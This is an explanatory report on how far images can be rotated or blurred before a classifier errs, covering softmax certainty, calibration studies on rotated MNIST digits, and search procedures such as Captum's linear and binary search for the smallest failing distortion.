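# How far an image can be rotated or distorted before a classifier gets it wrong

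## How one image is tested across a range of distortion

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or the thousand kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and people usually grade them by accuracy, the share of test images for which the predicted class matches the label. Everyday pictures are more often tilted or blurred than those in a test set, and a distortion test measures how much of this a classifier can handle. In the simplest version, the tester runs the model repeatedly on one picture, distorting it more each time, and records every output. This series of runs is called a sweep, and the number that sets the strength of the distortion at each step, such as an angle in degrees, is the distortion level.

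### From scores to probabilities

A network that chooses among K classes first computes K raw scores, z_1 to z_K, known as logits. They can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) and most of the literature call that probability the model's confidence. This report calls it certainty, because it measures how strongly the model favours its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

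Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. A class with probability 0.55 leads a rival at 0.40 by just 0.32 in raw score, while a class at 0.91 leads one at 0.05 by 2.9. The probabilities must also add up to one over the listed classes, so a standard classifier cannot indicate that a picture resembles none of them. Distortion may lower every score and still leave one class with a very high probability, as long as that class's score falls less than the rest.

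A certainty of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of being right. A model is calibrated when its certainty matches how often it is right, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated on several vision and language tasks. *The Devil is in the Margin* traces the problem to the usual training objective, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the true class gets probability 1 and all others get 0, so training keeps widening the gap between the top score and the others.

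### Rotating a grid of pixels

A parametric distortion is a rule T that takes an image x and a level θ and returns a changed image, T(x, θ). For rotation, θ is the angle, and T(x, 0) is ordinarily the original image. Other distortions leave the image unchanged at a different level. For example, Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion*, vary size and brightness from 0.7 to 1.3, where 1 means no change.

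Rotation sounds like a pure change of position, but on a grid of pixels it takes three operations. The coordinates move first. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, send the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ

Rotating an image by 20° moves the pixel at (10, 0), measured from the centre of rotation, to (9.40, 3.42), where the grid has no pixel. If the test includes a shift, that is added to the new position. Software therefore commonly works backwards from each pixel of the new image, finding the position in the old image that its content came from and estimating a value there by interpolation. With rotation alone, the new pixel at (10, 0) comes from the old position (9.40, −3.42), which lies among four old pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest one,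 at (9, −3), and tends to leave jagged edges. Bilinear interpolation averages all four, here with weights of about 0.35, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.17, which blurs the picture slightly. Engstrom and colleagues use bilinear interpolation. The *RandomRotation* function in the PyTorch software library uses nearest neighbour by default.

Then there are the corners. A square turned by 45° no longer fits its frame, and testers deal with this in ways that are not equivalent:

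- PyTorch's default keeps the frame, cuts off whatever sticks out and fills the empty triangles with black. An optional setting enlarges the canvas instead. A 28-pixel square then needs about 40 pixels at 45°, and a tester whose model accepts only 28 must shrink the object to fit.
- Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, enlarges the canvas, rotates, and crops to the largest upright rectangle that contains no border. For a square image the side of that crop is 1/(|cos θ| + |sin θ|) of the original, or 78% at 20° and 71% at 45°. Scaling it back to full size magnifies the object by 1.28 and 1.41.
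- *TSS* (2020), a work on proving robustness mathematically, blackens every pixel farther from the centre than half the shorter side. The visible disc then has the same outline at every angle, at the cost of about a fifth of a square image, even at 0°.

Changing the rotation angle may also change an image's blur, size or missing content. Engstrom and colleagues tested the effect of missing content by placing images on a larger black canvas before rotating them, so that nothing fell outside the frame. Accuracy still dropped, and *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) concludes that lost content does not explain the errors. But both versions contain a tilted black edge, so this comparison cannot rule out that the edge affects accuracy.

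Woehrer found a subtler artifact in rotated JPEG photographs. JPEG compression processes images in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, leaving a faint grid that rotates with the photograph. Some networks that Woehrer trained to estimate rotation angles learned to use this grid instead of the image's content. Re-saving each training image as a JPEG after rotation suppressed the shortcut. The grid is less useful for classifying objects, but the finding shows that rotated files can contain artifacts that affect a network's output. Handwritten digits on a plain black background avoid most of these problems.

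### Four readings at each level

At each level the tester records the predicted class, the certainty, the true-class probability (the probability p_y the model gives the correct class y) and whether the prediction is right. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record these four items for every clean and distorted image in their study of 44 classifiers, *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. The certainty equals the true-class probability when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, the true-class probability is at most one minus the certainty.

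An invented example shows the readings at work. A tester turns a handwritten 7 counterclockwise in steps of 20°.

| Angle | Predicted class | Certainty | True-class probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 | right |
| 20° | 7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | right |
| 40° | 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 60° | 2 | 0.91 | 0.05 | wrong |

The smallest angle that produces an error lies between 20° and 40°, assuming there are no errors between 0° and 20°. Testing at 30° would halve that interval. The true-class probability falls with each increase in angle in the table. Certainty falls and then rises, and it is higher at 60°, where the answer is wrong, than at 20°, where the answer is right.

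Softmax makes this pattern easy to produce. Under bilinear interpolation the pixels of such a digit change without jumps as the angle grows, and so do the probabilities. For the prediction to switch from one class to another, the two must tie at some angle, and two equal shares of a total of one cannot exceed 0.5 each. Certainty must therefore have dipped to 0.5 or lower somewhere between 20° and 40°, and again between 40° and 60°, where the answer switched from 1 to 2. Low certainty marks the places where the model changes its answer. Between them it can be high on either side of the failure. (Nearest-neighbour interpolation moves pixels in jumps, and there the argument holds only roughly.)

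*Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) reports a related effect in real tests on digits. Its system tries several rotations of the input and keeps the one with the highest confidence. This greatly improved accuracy on severely rotated digits but lowered it on upright ones, because an unnecessary rotation sometimes scored higher. The models use regression scores instead of softmax probabilities, so the result is a parallel rather than direct confirmation.

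The true-class probability also shows the effect of distortion before the classifier makes an error. In the table, it drops from 0.99 to 0.80 while the answer stays 7. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models that answer questions about pictures, the right answer can similarly still rank first while the model's support for it shrinks. This drop matters when a system acts only on predictions above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, a system using the invented classifier would discard the correct answer at 20° and act on the wrong one at 60°.

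### Breaking point and failure set

Write f(x) for the class that the model predicts for image x, and suppose the tester covers all angles from −a to b. The failure set of the image contains every level in that range at which the model is wrong:

F(x) = { θ in [−a, b] : f(T(x, θ)) ≠ y }

The breaking point is the smallest failing level in one direction. Rotation has two directions and so two breaking points:

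θ₊(x) = min { θ : θ in F(x), θ ≥ 0 }
θ₋(x) = min { |θ| : θ in F(x), θ ≤ 0 }

The breaking points for clockwise and counterclockwise rotation need not match. Turning a 7 counterclockwise brings its slanting stem upright, like the stroke of a 1, while turning it clockwise tips the stem towards the horizontal. Nguyen and colleagues test rotation only from 0° to 90°, so they don't examine the other direction. Blur and compression have only one direction, as do the effects in *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), which uses an image generator to add growing amounts of snow, fog or cartoon style to a picture. Its "failure point" is the same as the breaking point: the smallest amount at which the classifier gets that picture wrong.

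If the model already misclassifies the undistorted image, both breaking points are zero and the tester learns nothing about rotation from the sweep. If the model never fails in one direction, the tester can record only that any breaking point there lies beyond the end of the range. On a continuous scale, the model's answer may still count as right at the exact angle of the tie. The failing angles then have no minimum, so the tester uses their greatest lower bound instead.

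The failure set starts at the breaking point but may have gaps, where the classifier gets the image right again at a larger distortion. *Invariance-inducing regularization* shows an image that a standard model classifies correctly at most of the tested rotations but mistakes for an airplane at one of them.

### Does the label survive?

Scoring a prediction as right or wrong means comparing it with the label someone gave to the undistorted image. This comparison makes sense only if T(x, θ) still shows an object of class y. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) explicitly assume that the changes they apply, such as rotation, preserve the true label. The assumption fails for digits at some angles, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. More often, the picture degrades until nobody could name the object, and an error at that level is hardly the model's fault.

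One remedy is to base the range on human performance. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, ran recognition experiments with about 2,000 participants on eight distortions, and required that any change that doesn't affect human performance shouldn't affect the model's either. They measure visual change on a scale that starts at 0, rather than the raw distortion level, because brightening helps a dark photograph but harms a bright one. For artificial frost, their accuracy requirement applies up to a visual change of 0.84. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the approach to the full range, from the untouched image to complete loss of visible information, and found a wider gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown.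 The approach does not transfer directly to rotation, because the image-quality formula behind Hu and colleagues' scale suits changes that resemble fading and added noise, and none of their eight distortions is a rotation.

Dünkel and colleagues filter their images automatically instead. Their filter removed 88% of the generated pictures that no longer showed the intended class, along with 12% of the good ones. An older filter, based on matching images to text, removed 90% of the bad pictures but also 36% of the good ones. Bad pictures that stay in the test are counted as model errors, while removing hard but valid pictures makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Arif and colleagues tried a statistical measure of image realism and found that recognisable and unrecognisable pictures could get the same score, so they leave the cut-off to someone who knows the application. A tester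 working with a single image can check by eye whether it still shows the intended class.

### Why keep the result for each image

A dataset-level test runs N images at one level and takes the share that the model gets right, which Arif and colleagues write in essence as

r(θ) = (1/N) × (number of images i with f(T(x_i, θ)) = y_i)

Nguyen and colleagues rotated a set of small photographs by 20°, and a network's accuracy on them fell from 99% to 82%, although people still recognised the objects easily. Someone who requires 95% accuracy can conclude that the model is not reliable at 20°. A single image cannot support that conclusion, because the angle at which it is misclassified applies only to that image and that model.

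Testing each image across the range of angles shows which images fail and the angle at which each begins to fail. The dataset's 82% score can be calculated by counting these results, but they can't be recovered from the score. Dünkel and colleagues plotted the failure points of whole sets of images and found that failures accumulate gradually under snow, while most failures under cartoon style occur near one level of distortion. An average over all levels would obscure that difference.

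Accuracy alone can also fail to show what went wrong. Wei and colleagues construct a case with two images of the same class. Their true-class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 before distortion and 0.6 and 0.2 afterwards, with the remainder going to a single wrong class. The system acts only on predictions with a certainty of at least 0.8. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% whichever original each distorted image came from. If the first image went from 0.9 to 0.6, the system still classifies it correctly but no longer acts on the answer. If it went from 0.9 to 0.2, the system now acts on a wrong answer where it used to act on a right one. Distinguishing these cases requires records that link each distorted image to its original.

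Such records can also help predict which images a model will get wrong when someone photographs them from a screen or a paper print. Wei and colleagues took images that a model classified correctly when clean and ranked them by their average true-class probability under artificial distortions. Under mild conditions, the 20% ranked riskiest included 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those on paper. Ranking by certainty on the clean image found 58% and 36%, and a random 20% would include about 20%. When they gave each image the scores of another image from the same class, the ranking got worse, so part of the signal was specific to the individual image.

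## A rotated handwritten digit: certainty compared with the true label

Two well-known experiments each rotate a single handwritten 1 through a series of angles. The digit comes from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Both experiments use versions of LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, trained on the digits without added rotation. They test whether a network's outputs can be used to detect when rotation makes its answer wrong.

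### Switching units off at random

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, built their test on dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each step. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, so the same picture produced slightly different scores on every run. Averaging T runs gives the probability of class k:

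p_k = (1/T) × (p_k in run 1 + … + p_k in run T)

The spread across runs indicates how far the answer depends on which units happen to be active.

They rotated the 1 through twelve positions and ran the network 100 times on each, randomly switching off each unit before the last layer with probability 0.5. The predicted classes were 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7. The prediction therefore becomes wrong between the fifth and sixth positions, but their figure shows the rotated pictures without giving their angles in degrees. It also plots the probabilities for the three highest-scoring digits as clouds of points, with one point per run. In the first picture, the cloud of raw scores for 1 is well separated from the others. In the middle pictures, which the network classifies as 5, the clouds overlap and the softmax output varies greatly from run to run.

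Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier is choosing only between 5 and 7, and that over five runs with dropout on, the 5 leads by 6, 4, 2, 0 and −2 in raw score. The probabilities of a 5 are then 0.998, 0.98, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, which average 0.70. A single run with dropout off would use roughly the average lead, 2, and give 0.88, which would not show how much the five runs disagree. Gal and Ghahramani suggest passing images with this kind of disagreement to a person. They measure the disagreement by entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, or by the variation ratio, which is the share of runs that differ from the most common answer.

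### Measuring a lack of evidence

In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) rotated a handwritten 1 counterclockwise from 0° to 180°. Their softmax network classified it correctly at small angles, as a 2 from 60° to 100°, and as a 5 from 110° to 130°. The paper plots the probabilities of the wrong answers without listing them, and describes them as "quite high". Sensoy's notebook, *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, repeats the demonstration in steps of 10° and plots only digits whose probability reaches 0.5 at some angle. Gal and Ghahramani's network instead predicted 1, then 5, then 7, so the angles at which a classifier fails depend on the image and the network.

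Softmax allows such errors because it only divides probability among the known classes. Gal and Ghahramani add that a score that rises across the training examples can keep rising beyond them, and softmax then pushes the probability towards 1 where the network has seen no data.

Sensoy and colleagues replaced softmax with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative, and treated each output as an amount of evidence e_k for class k. With K classes:

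S = (e_1 + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)
p_k = (e_k + 1) / S
u = K / S

The uncertainty u equals 1 when there is no evidence for any class, and every class then gets the same probability. With ten digits, if there are 40 units of evidence for one digit and none for the others, S is 50, u is 0.2 and that digit's probability is 0.82.

With two classes, softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the raw outputs. Outputs of 12 and 8 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and so do outputs of 4 and 0. When the outputs are treated as evidence, their total also affects the result. The first pair then gives probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41 with an uncertainty of 0.09, and the second gives 0.83 and 0.17 with an uncertainty of 0.33.

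Training rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for wrong ones. The penalty reaches full weight only after ten passes through the data, so that the network can still learn digits it misclassifies early in training. The class probabilities for the rotated 1 dropped sharply after about 50°, and the uncertainty rose. Accuracy on ordinary test digits was 99.3%, compared with 99.4% for softmax.

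Sensoy's notebook prints exact outputs for a different kind of unfamiliar picture, a 0 laid over a 6. The softmax network classified it as a 0 with a certainty of 0.90. The evidential network assigned no evidence to any digit and gave an uncertainty of 1.0. Two variants with different training formulas gave uncertainties of 0.73 and 0.85, so a cut-off that suits one variant may not suit another.

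The method can still fail. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes high uncertainty in the absence of evidence as an aim of the training, but training on upright digits cannot guarantee it for rotated ones. TorchUncertainty's *Deep Evidential Classification on a Toy Example*, a tutorial for a software library, tests four digits at 0°, 45° and 90°. In one published run, the network classified a 1 correctly at 45° with S = 12.0, an uncertainty of 0.83. At 90° it classified the same digit as a 2 with S = 35.5, an uncertainty of only 0.28. In the same run, it classified a 2 as a 4 at 45° but correctly at 90°, so errors do not always persist as the rotation increases.

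The run also included a 7 and a 0 for which the network produced practically no evidence for any digit at 90°. All ten probabilities were about equal, and the program printed "0" for both. Scoring by label alone would count the 0 as correct and the 7 as wrong, although the network had recognised neither.

### Right, wrong and certain

A tester comparing certainty with the true label needs to distinguish three outcomes, because a system that acts only above a certainty threshold treats them differently.

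| Outcome | Example from the rotated 1 | Effect of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right and certain | The upright digit in both experiments | The system acts correctly |
| Wrong and uncertain | The pictures that Gal and Ghahramani's network read as 5 | The system can ask a person |
| Wrong and certain | The softmax errors of Sensoy and colleagues between 60° and 130° | The system acts on the error |

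The breaking point is the same whether the first error is certain or uncertain. Dropout and evidential outputs may therefore leave the breaking point where it was and still make the classifier safer to use. (An answer can also be right and uncertain, like the tutorial's 1 at 45°. The cost there is an unnecessary check.)

### Calibration as the angle grows

A single digit cannot show whether a model is calibrated, since that takes many predictions. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts N predictions into groups of similar certainty. For each group B it takes the gap between accuracy and average certainty, and weights it by the size of the group:

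ECE = sum over groups of (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − average certainty(B)|

If the predictions in a group have an average certainty of 0.9 and 60% of them are right, that group's gap is 0.3.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven methods on MNIST digits rotated by increasing angles. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all of them and hardly separated the methods, but the Brier score did separate them. This score is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and its ideal value (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), averaged over the classes, so lower is better. In the earlier invented example of a rotated 7, accuracy counts the two errors equally, but the Brier score is about 0.07 for the uncertain error at 40° and about 0.17 for the certain error at 60°.

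Ovadia and colleagues present the results for each angle as curves. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, calculated numerical results from the same predictions. For each image, they listed the most probable digits until their probabilities added up to at least 95%, then checked whether the list contained the true digit. The rotated columns show averages over twelve angles, from 15° to 180°.

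| Method | True digit listed, unrotated | True digit listed, rotated | Average list length, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.7% | 47% | 1.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 99.9% | 52% | 2.3 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 99.8% | 52% | 2.1 |
| Dropout | 99.9% | 55% | 2.3 |
| Variational inference | 99.97% | 71% | 4.9 |

At 15°, every method's lists still included the true digit at least 95% of the time. Over all twelve angles, the lists from ordinary softmax left out the true digit in 53% of cases. The digits left off a list have a combined probability of at most 5%, so softmax gave the true digit a probability of 5% or less in more than half of the rotated images. Its average accuracy must have been 47% or lower, because the predicted digit is always on the list.

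Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by one number, chosen on held-out images so that certainty matches accuracy. A divisor of 2 lowers a two-class certainty of 0.98 to 0.88 at every rotation angle. Ovadia and colleagues found that this calibrates a model well on ordinary test images but doesn't guarantee calibration on shifted ones. Variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight instead of one value, was the least accurate method on unrotated digits but had the best Brier score under large shifts. The table shows that it kept more true digits on its lists because it listed almost half of all the digits.

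The ranking was different on photographs. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion, at five strengths, to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, did best overall. Their median calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.049 for temperature scaling and 0.127 for ordinary softmax. So although rotated MNIST demonstrates the problem well, it is a poor guide to choosing a remedy.

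### What later work changed

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt the remedies that need less computation. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained small networks to fit a known curve and left a gap in the training data. Two Bayesian reference methods became more uncertain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the uncertainty from dropout stayed roughly constant. If the same happened with images, dropout would give little extra warning as a digit was rotated away from the training data. But these networks predicted a continuous value instead of classifying images, so the result does not overturn Gal and Ghahramani's demonstration.

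*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) likewise describes dropout as less well calibrated than ensembles, largely because its results depend on the share of units it switches off. Djupskås and colleagues got a more sensible pattern by combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points, but this loses much of dropout's saving in computation.

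Imitating an ensemble inside one network has problems too. BatchEnsemble gives each member a small set of learned adjustments to shared weights. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that its accuracy and calibration were much like those of one ordinary network, on both clean and distorted CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST its members were nearly identical, and averaging their predictions can expose uncertainty only where they disagree.

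Researchers still use gradual rotation to test calibration. *Improving Deep Ensembles by Estimating Confusion Matrices* (2025) plots accuracy, calibration error and Brier score for MNIST at increasing angles, as evidence for a new way to combine an ensemble's votes.

### Choosing an angle by confidence

*Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees*, published in January 2026, describes a system that uses small groups of decision trees. Each branching point multiplies the pixels by a set of weights and sends the image left or right according to the sum. The system tries rotations of −40°, −20°, 0°, 20° and 40° and keeps the one with the highest confidence. It measures confidence by how far the image lies from the dividing boundaries along its path through each tree, added up over three trees.

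One version of the trees gave these accuracies on the 10,000 test digits:

| Rotation of the input | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| −60° | 17.7% | 43.0% |
| −40° | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| −20° | 75.1% | 60.2% |
| 0° | 92.4% | 60.1% |
| 20° | 77.3% | 58.6% |
| 40° | 37.3% | 55.5% |
| 60° | 17.6% | 39.6% |

The search raised accuracy by 25 percentage points at −60° but lowered it by 32 points on upright digits. It also lowered accuracy at 20° in either direction, and average accuracy over the seven angles rose only from 50.7% to 53.5%. An image can be far from every boundary and still be misclassified, so this kind of confidence is a weak sign of correctness.

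The paper proposes favouring 0°, or accepting a rotation only when it raises confidence by a set margin. It reports no test of either remedy, and its results come from a single training run. A strict margin would protect upright digits but block some useful corrections.

### When rotation changes the label

A 6 rotated by 180° becomes a 9, but its label remains 6. Scoring against that label counts a prediction of "9" with a certainty of 0.99 as a confident error, even though the prediction matches the rotated image. It also counts "6" as correct, although most people would reject that reading.

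Rotating a dataset can make many of its original labels wrong. Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026), in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations*, generated a test set with 1,000 images of each digit at each angle, up to 90°, and note that pairs such as 6 and 9 become ambiguous when rotated. If someone turned the same set by 180°, a perfect reader would read every 6 as a 9 and every 9 as a 6, and could score at most 80% against the original labels.

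Other digits, such as 0 and 8, look much the same upside down. Kompa and colleagues found that after about 120° of rotation the lists began to include the true digit more often again, and suggest that this symmetry is the likely reason. Part of the recovery at large angles may therefore come from the shapes of the digits rather than from the network tolerating rotation better.

A 1 turned upside down is still a 1, but at 90° it is a horizontal bar, which a person who didn't know it had been rotated might not take for a digit. Sensoy and colleagues treat high uncertainty as the right response to such a picture, whereas with a failure set, any answer other than "1" counts as an error. A tester has to choose between these standards before the sweep. A tester who limits the recognition test to angles at which people still give the original label can use the excluded angles to test separately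 whether the network becomes uncertain when the picture no longer has a clear answer.

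## A truck photograph: searching for the smallest distortion that causes an error

A tester needs a search procedure to find the level of distortion that causes an error without inspecting every output by eye. Captum, Facebook's open-source library for examining PyTorch models, includes one, and its tutorial demonstrates it on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck. The classifier is a small network with two layers that detect local patterns and three that combine them. It classifies the undistorted truck correctly with a confidence of 0.9997 but gets only 57% of 505 test images right, so the truck is one of its easier pictures.

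### A hundred random rotations

The tutorial first rotates the truck by 100 random angles of up to 30° in either direction. The network classifies 99 of the copies correctly. The probability it gives the true class averages 0.883 and ranges from 0.19 to 0.9998, which is slightly higher than for the upright picture.

These numbers show that rotating the truck by 30° or less can cause an error, but they don't show at which angle. AttackComparator, the function that produced them, keeps the mean, maximum and minimum of each reading and discards the angles. The 0.19 almost certainly belongs to the one misclassified copy, but the output doesn't link the two, and the error could have occurred at 5° or at 29°.

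Random angles are also an inefficient way to find a narrow failure. One error in 100 suggests that about 1% of the 60° range fails, or 0.6°. If 3% failed, about a fifth of such tests would still show one error or none. All 100 random angles have a 19% chance of missing a failing band 1° wide, while 61 angles spaced 1° apart always hit it.

The tutorial repeats the test on the 505 images:

| Condition | Share of images classified correctly |
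|---|---|
| Upright | 57% |
| Random rotation, average over all attempts | 49% |
| Right on every attempt | 7.5% |
| Right on at least one attempt | 87.5% |

The classifier got more images right at some random angle than it did upright, so it must have got at least 30% of the images wrong upright but right after some rotation. For those images, a search that stops at the first error would end at 0° and miss the angles at which the classifier is correct.

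### Two ways to search

Captum's search function is called MinParamPerturbation. The tester supplies a model, an image with its label, a distortion function, and the lowest level, highest level and step size to use. By default the function searches linearly:

1. Distort the image at the lowest level and run the model.
2. If the prediction is wrong, stop and return the level together with the distorted image.
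3. If it is right, raise the level by one step and run the model again.
4. Stop when the level reaches the maximum, without testing the maximum itself.

The other mode is binary search, also called bisection. Captum's source code carries it out as follows:

1. Take the lowest and highest levels as the two ends of an interval.
2. Test the level halfway between them, rounded down to a whole number of steps above the lower end.
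3. If the prediction is wrong, record that level and make it the new upper end. If it is right, make it the new lower end.
4. Repeat until the ends are one step apart, run the model once more at the lower end, and return the smallest failing level recorded.

The last run matters only if the lower end has never moved, because it is then the first test of the starting level. Otherwise it repeats an earlier test.

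Linear search runs the model once for each level up to and including the first error. For rotations from 0° to 60° in steps of 1°, that takes at most 60 runs. Binary search halves the interval each time and takes at most 7. With steps of 0.01°, linear search takes at most 6,000 runs and binary search at most about 14. The code can group several distorted copies into one call, which saves time but doesn't reduce the computation per image.

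The function only searches upwards from the lowest level. A tester who enters a range from −30° to 30° gets the failing angle nearest to −30°, not the one nearest to 0°. Finding the smallest failing angle in each direction takes two separate searches that start at 0°.

Captum's *Robustness* documentation also recommends searching one image at a time. By default, a group of images counts as correct only if the model gets all of them right, so a search on the group returns the distortion level at which the model first gets any image wrong.

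### Blurring the truck

For the truck, the tutorial uses a linear search, trying Gaussian blurs in order of increasing kernel size. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the kernel size is the width of that neighbourhood in pixels. The tutorial sets a range of 1 to 31 in steps of 2, excluding 31, so the largest size it could test is 29. The first error came at size 7, when the network classified the truck as a car.

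The amount of blur depends on sigma as well as kernel size. Sigma sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and PyTorch's *GaussianBlur* draws it at random between 0.1 and 2.0 each time it runs, unless the tester fixes it. At size 7 with a sigma of 0.5, the central pixel keeps 79% of the weight along each axis. At size 3 with a sigma of 2.0, it keeps only 36%, so the smaller kernel blurs more here. An answer in the forum thread *torchvision.transforms.GaussianBlur occasionally returns its input unchanged, and doesn't behave deterministically* explains that a small enough sigma leaves the picture practically unblurred.

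The tutorial therefore makes up to five attempts at each size, and a single error is enough to end the search. Sizes 1, 3 and 5 passed all their attempts, which took 15 runs, and the error came somewhere in the next five. (Five of the 15 were wasted, since a kernel one pixel wide changes nothing.)

Suppose at some size the network fails only when sigma exceeds 1.6. One attempt would find the error 21% of the time, and five attempts would find it 69% of the time. Another run with different random draws could therefore return a size other than 7. Extra attempts at each size tend to lower the reported size, because they give the network more chances to fail.

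Captum's documentation advises multiple attempts only for distortions with a random element. Rotating by a set angle gives the same picture every time, so repeating it adds nothing. For blur, a tester can remove the randomness by fixing a large kernel and searching over sigma instead. The level then measures the blur's strength, and one attempt is enough.

The tutorial's other search blanks out parts of the truck, starting with those that matter most to the network's score. It divides the picture into 64 squares of 16 pixels and reports that the network classifies the truck as a frog after 304 of the 1,024 pixels are blanked. But the code also blanks the square at the cut-off, so the true count is 320, and one square is already missing at level 0. Comparing the picture at level 0 with the original would reveal this kind of mistake.

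### When the search finds nothing

If no tested level causes an error, the function returns "None" for both the level and the image. After a linear search, this means the model was right at every level on the list, but a binary search tests only a handful of levels, so the model may still be wrong at others.

Random distortions make binary search even riskier. It would begin at size 15 on the tutorial's blur range. If all five attempts there happened to draw a small sigma, the search would discard every smaller size.

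The tester can also change what counts as an error by giving Captum a custom test of correctness, such as requiring a correct prediction with a certainty of at least 0.85. The search would then find the level of distortion at which a system using that threshold stops acting correctly. If the tester reverses the test and starts from a failing level, the search finds the next level at which the model is right again.

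### One image, three answers

In an invented example, a classifier gets an image right at 0°. As the image turns, the classifier fails from 21° to 24°, recovers, and fails again from 45° to 60°, so the breaking point is 21°.

A sweep in steps of 1° takes 22 runs to find the smallest angle that causes an error. A sweep in steps of 10° gets correct answers at 20°, 30° and 40°, so it reports 50°. Binary search starts at 30°, where the prediction is right, so it discards all smaller angles. It then tests 45° (wrong), 37°, 41°, 43° and 44° (all right), repeats 44°, and returns 45°.

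| Search | Model runs | Reported level |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1° | 22 | 21° |
| Every 4° | 7 | 24° |
| Every 5° | 10 | 45° |
| Every 10° | 6 | 50° |
| Bisection to 1° | 7 | 45° |

The 4° sweep does better than its step size would suggest, because 24° happens to be a multiple of 4. Shifting its starting point by 1° would make it test 21° and find the exact answer, while a 2° shift would make it test 22°. A step of 3° or less cannot skip this band, wherever the sweep starts.

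Bisection finds a real boundary, since the second run of errors begins at 45°. But a tester who takes 45° as the smallest rotation that causes an error will expect a correct answer at 22°, where the classifier is wrong. If the classifier failed only from 21° to 24°, bisection would test 30°, 45°, 52°, 56°, 58° and 59°, find no error and return "None".

### When bisection is safe

Bisection finds the breaking point reliably if the classifier never recovers within the range. Once it fails at some level, it must fail at every higher level up to the end:

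if θ is in F(x) and θ′ > θ, then θ′ is in F(x)

If the classifier fails at every angle above the smallest one that causes an error, one test at the midpoint halves the interval left to search. A correct answer rules out errors at smaller angles, and an error means that all larger angles also fail. Without this condition, a correct answer at 30° does not rule out an error at 21°.

The search cannot check the condition because it never returns to the half it has discarded. Knowing how the distortion works helps a little in judging whether the condition holds. Each increase in blur removes more detail, so a classifier that has failed is less likely to recover at a higher level, though it can still guess correctly from a nearly featureless picture. With rotation, however, a picture turned by 40° doesn't necessarily contain less information than one turned by 20°, and classifiers do get some real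 photographs right at angles between those that cause errors.

When the tester already knows one level that passes and a higher one that fails, bisection can rely on a weaker condition. It will find the switch from right to wrong if the model switches only once between those two levels. A single switch is much more plausible over an interval of 3° than over one of 60°.

### A coarse sweep, then refinement

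For most single images, it is better to sweep the whole range at a moderate step, without stopping at the first error, and then bisect each interval in which the result changes. On the invented image, a sweep from 0° to 60° in steps of 3° takes 21 runs and finds changes in three intervals: 18° to 21°, 24° to 27°, and 42° to 45°. Narrowing each of these to 0.1° takes five more runs. Finding the whole failure set therefore takes 36 runs, compared with 601 for a sweep in steps of 0.1°.

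Captum's function can do this only for the breaking point. A linear search in steps of 3° finds an error at 21° after eight runs, and a binary search between 18° and 21° then refines the result. In this example, the binary search tests 19° and 20°, finds no error and returns "None" because it does not test its upper limit. This result confirms 21° as the breaking point and does not mean that the classifier is still correct there.

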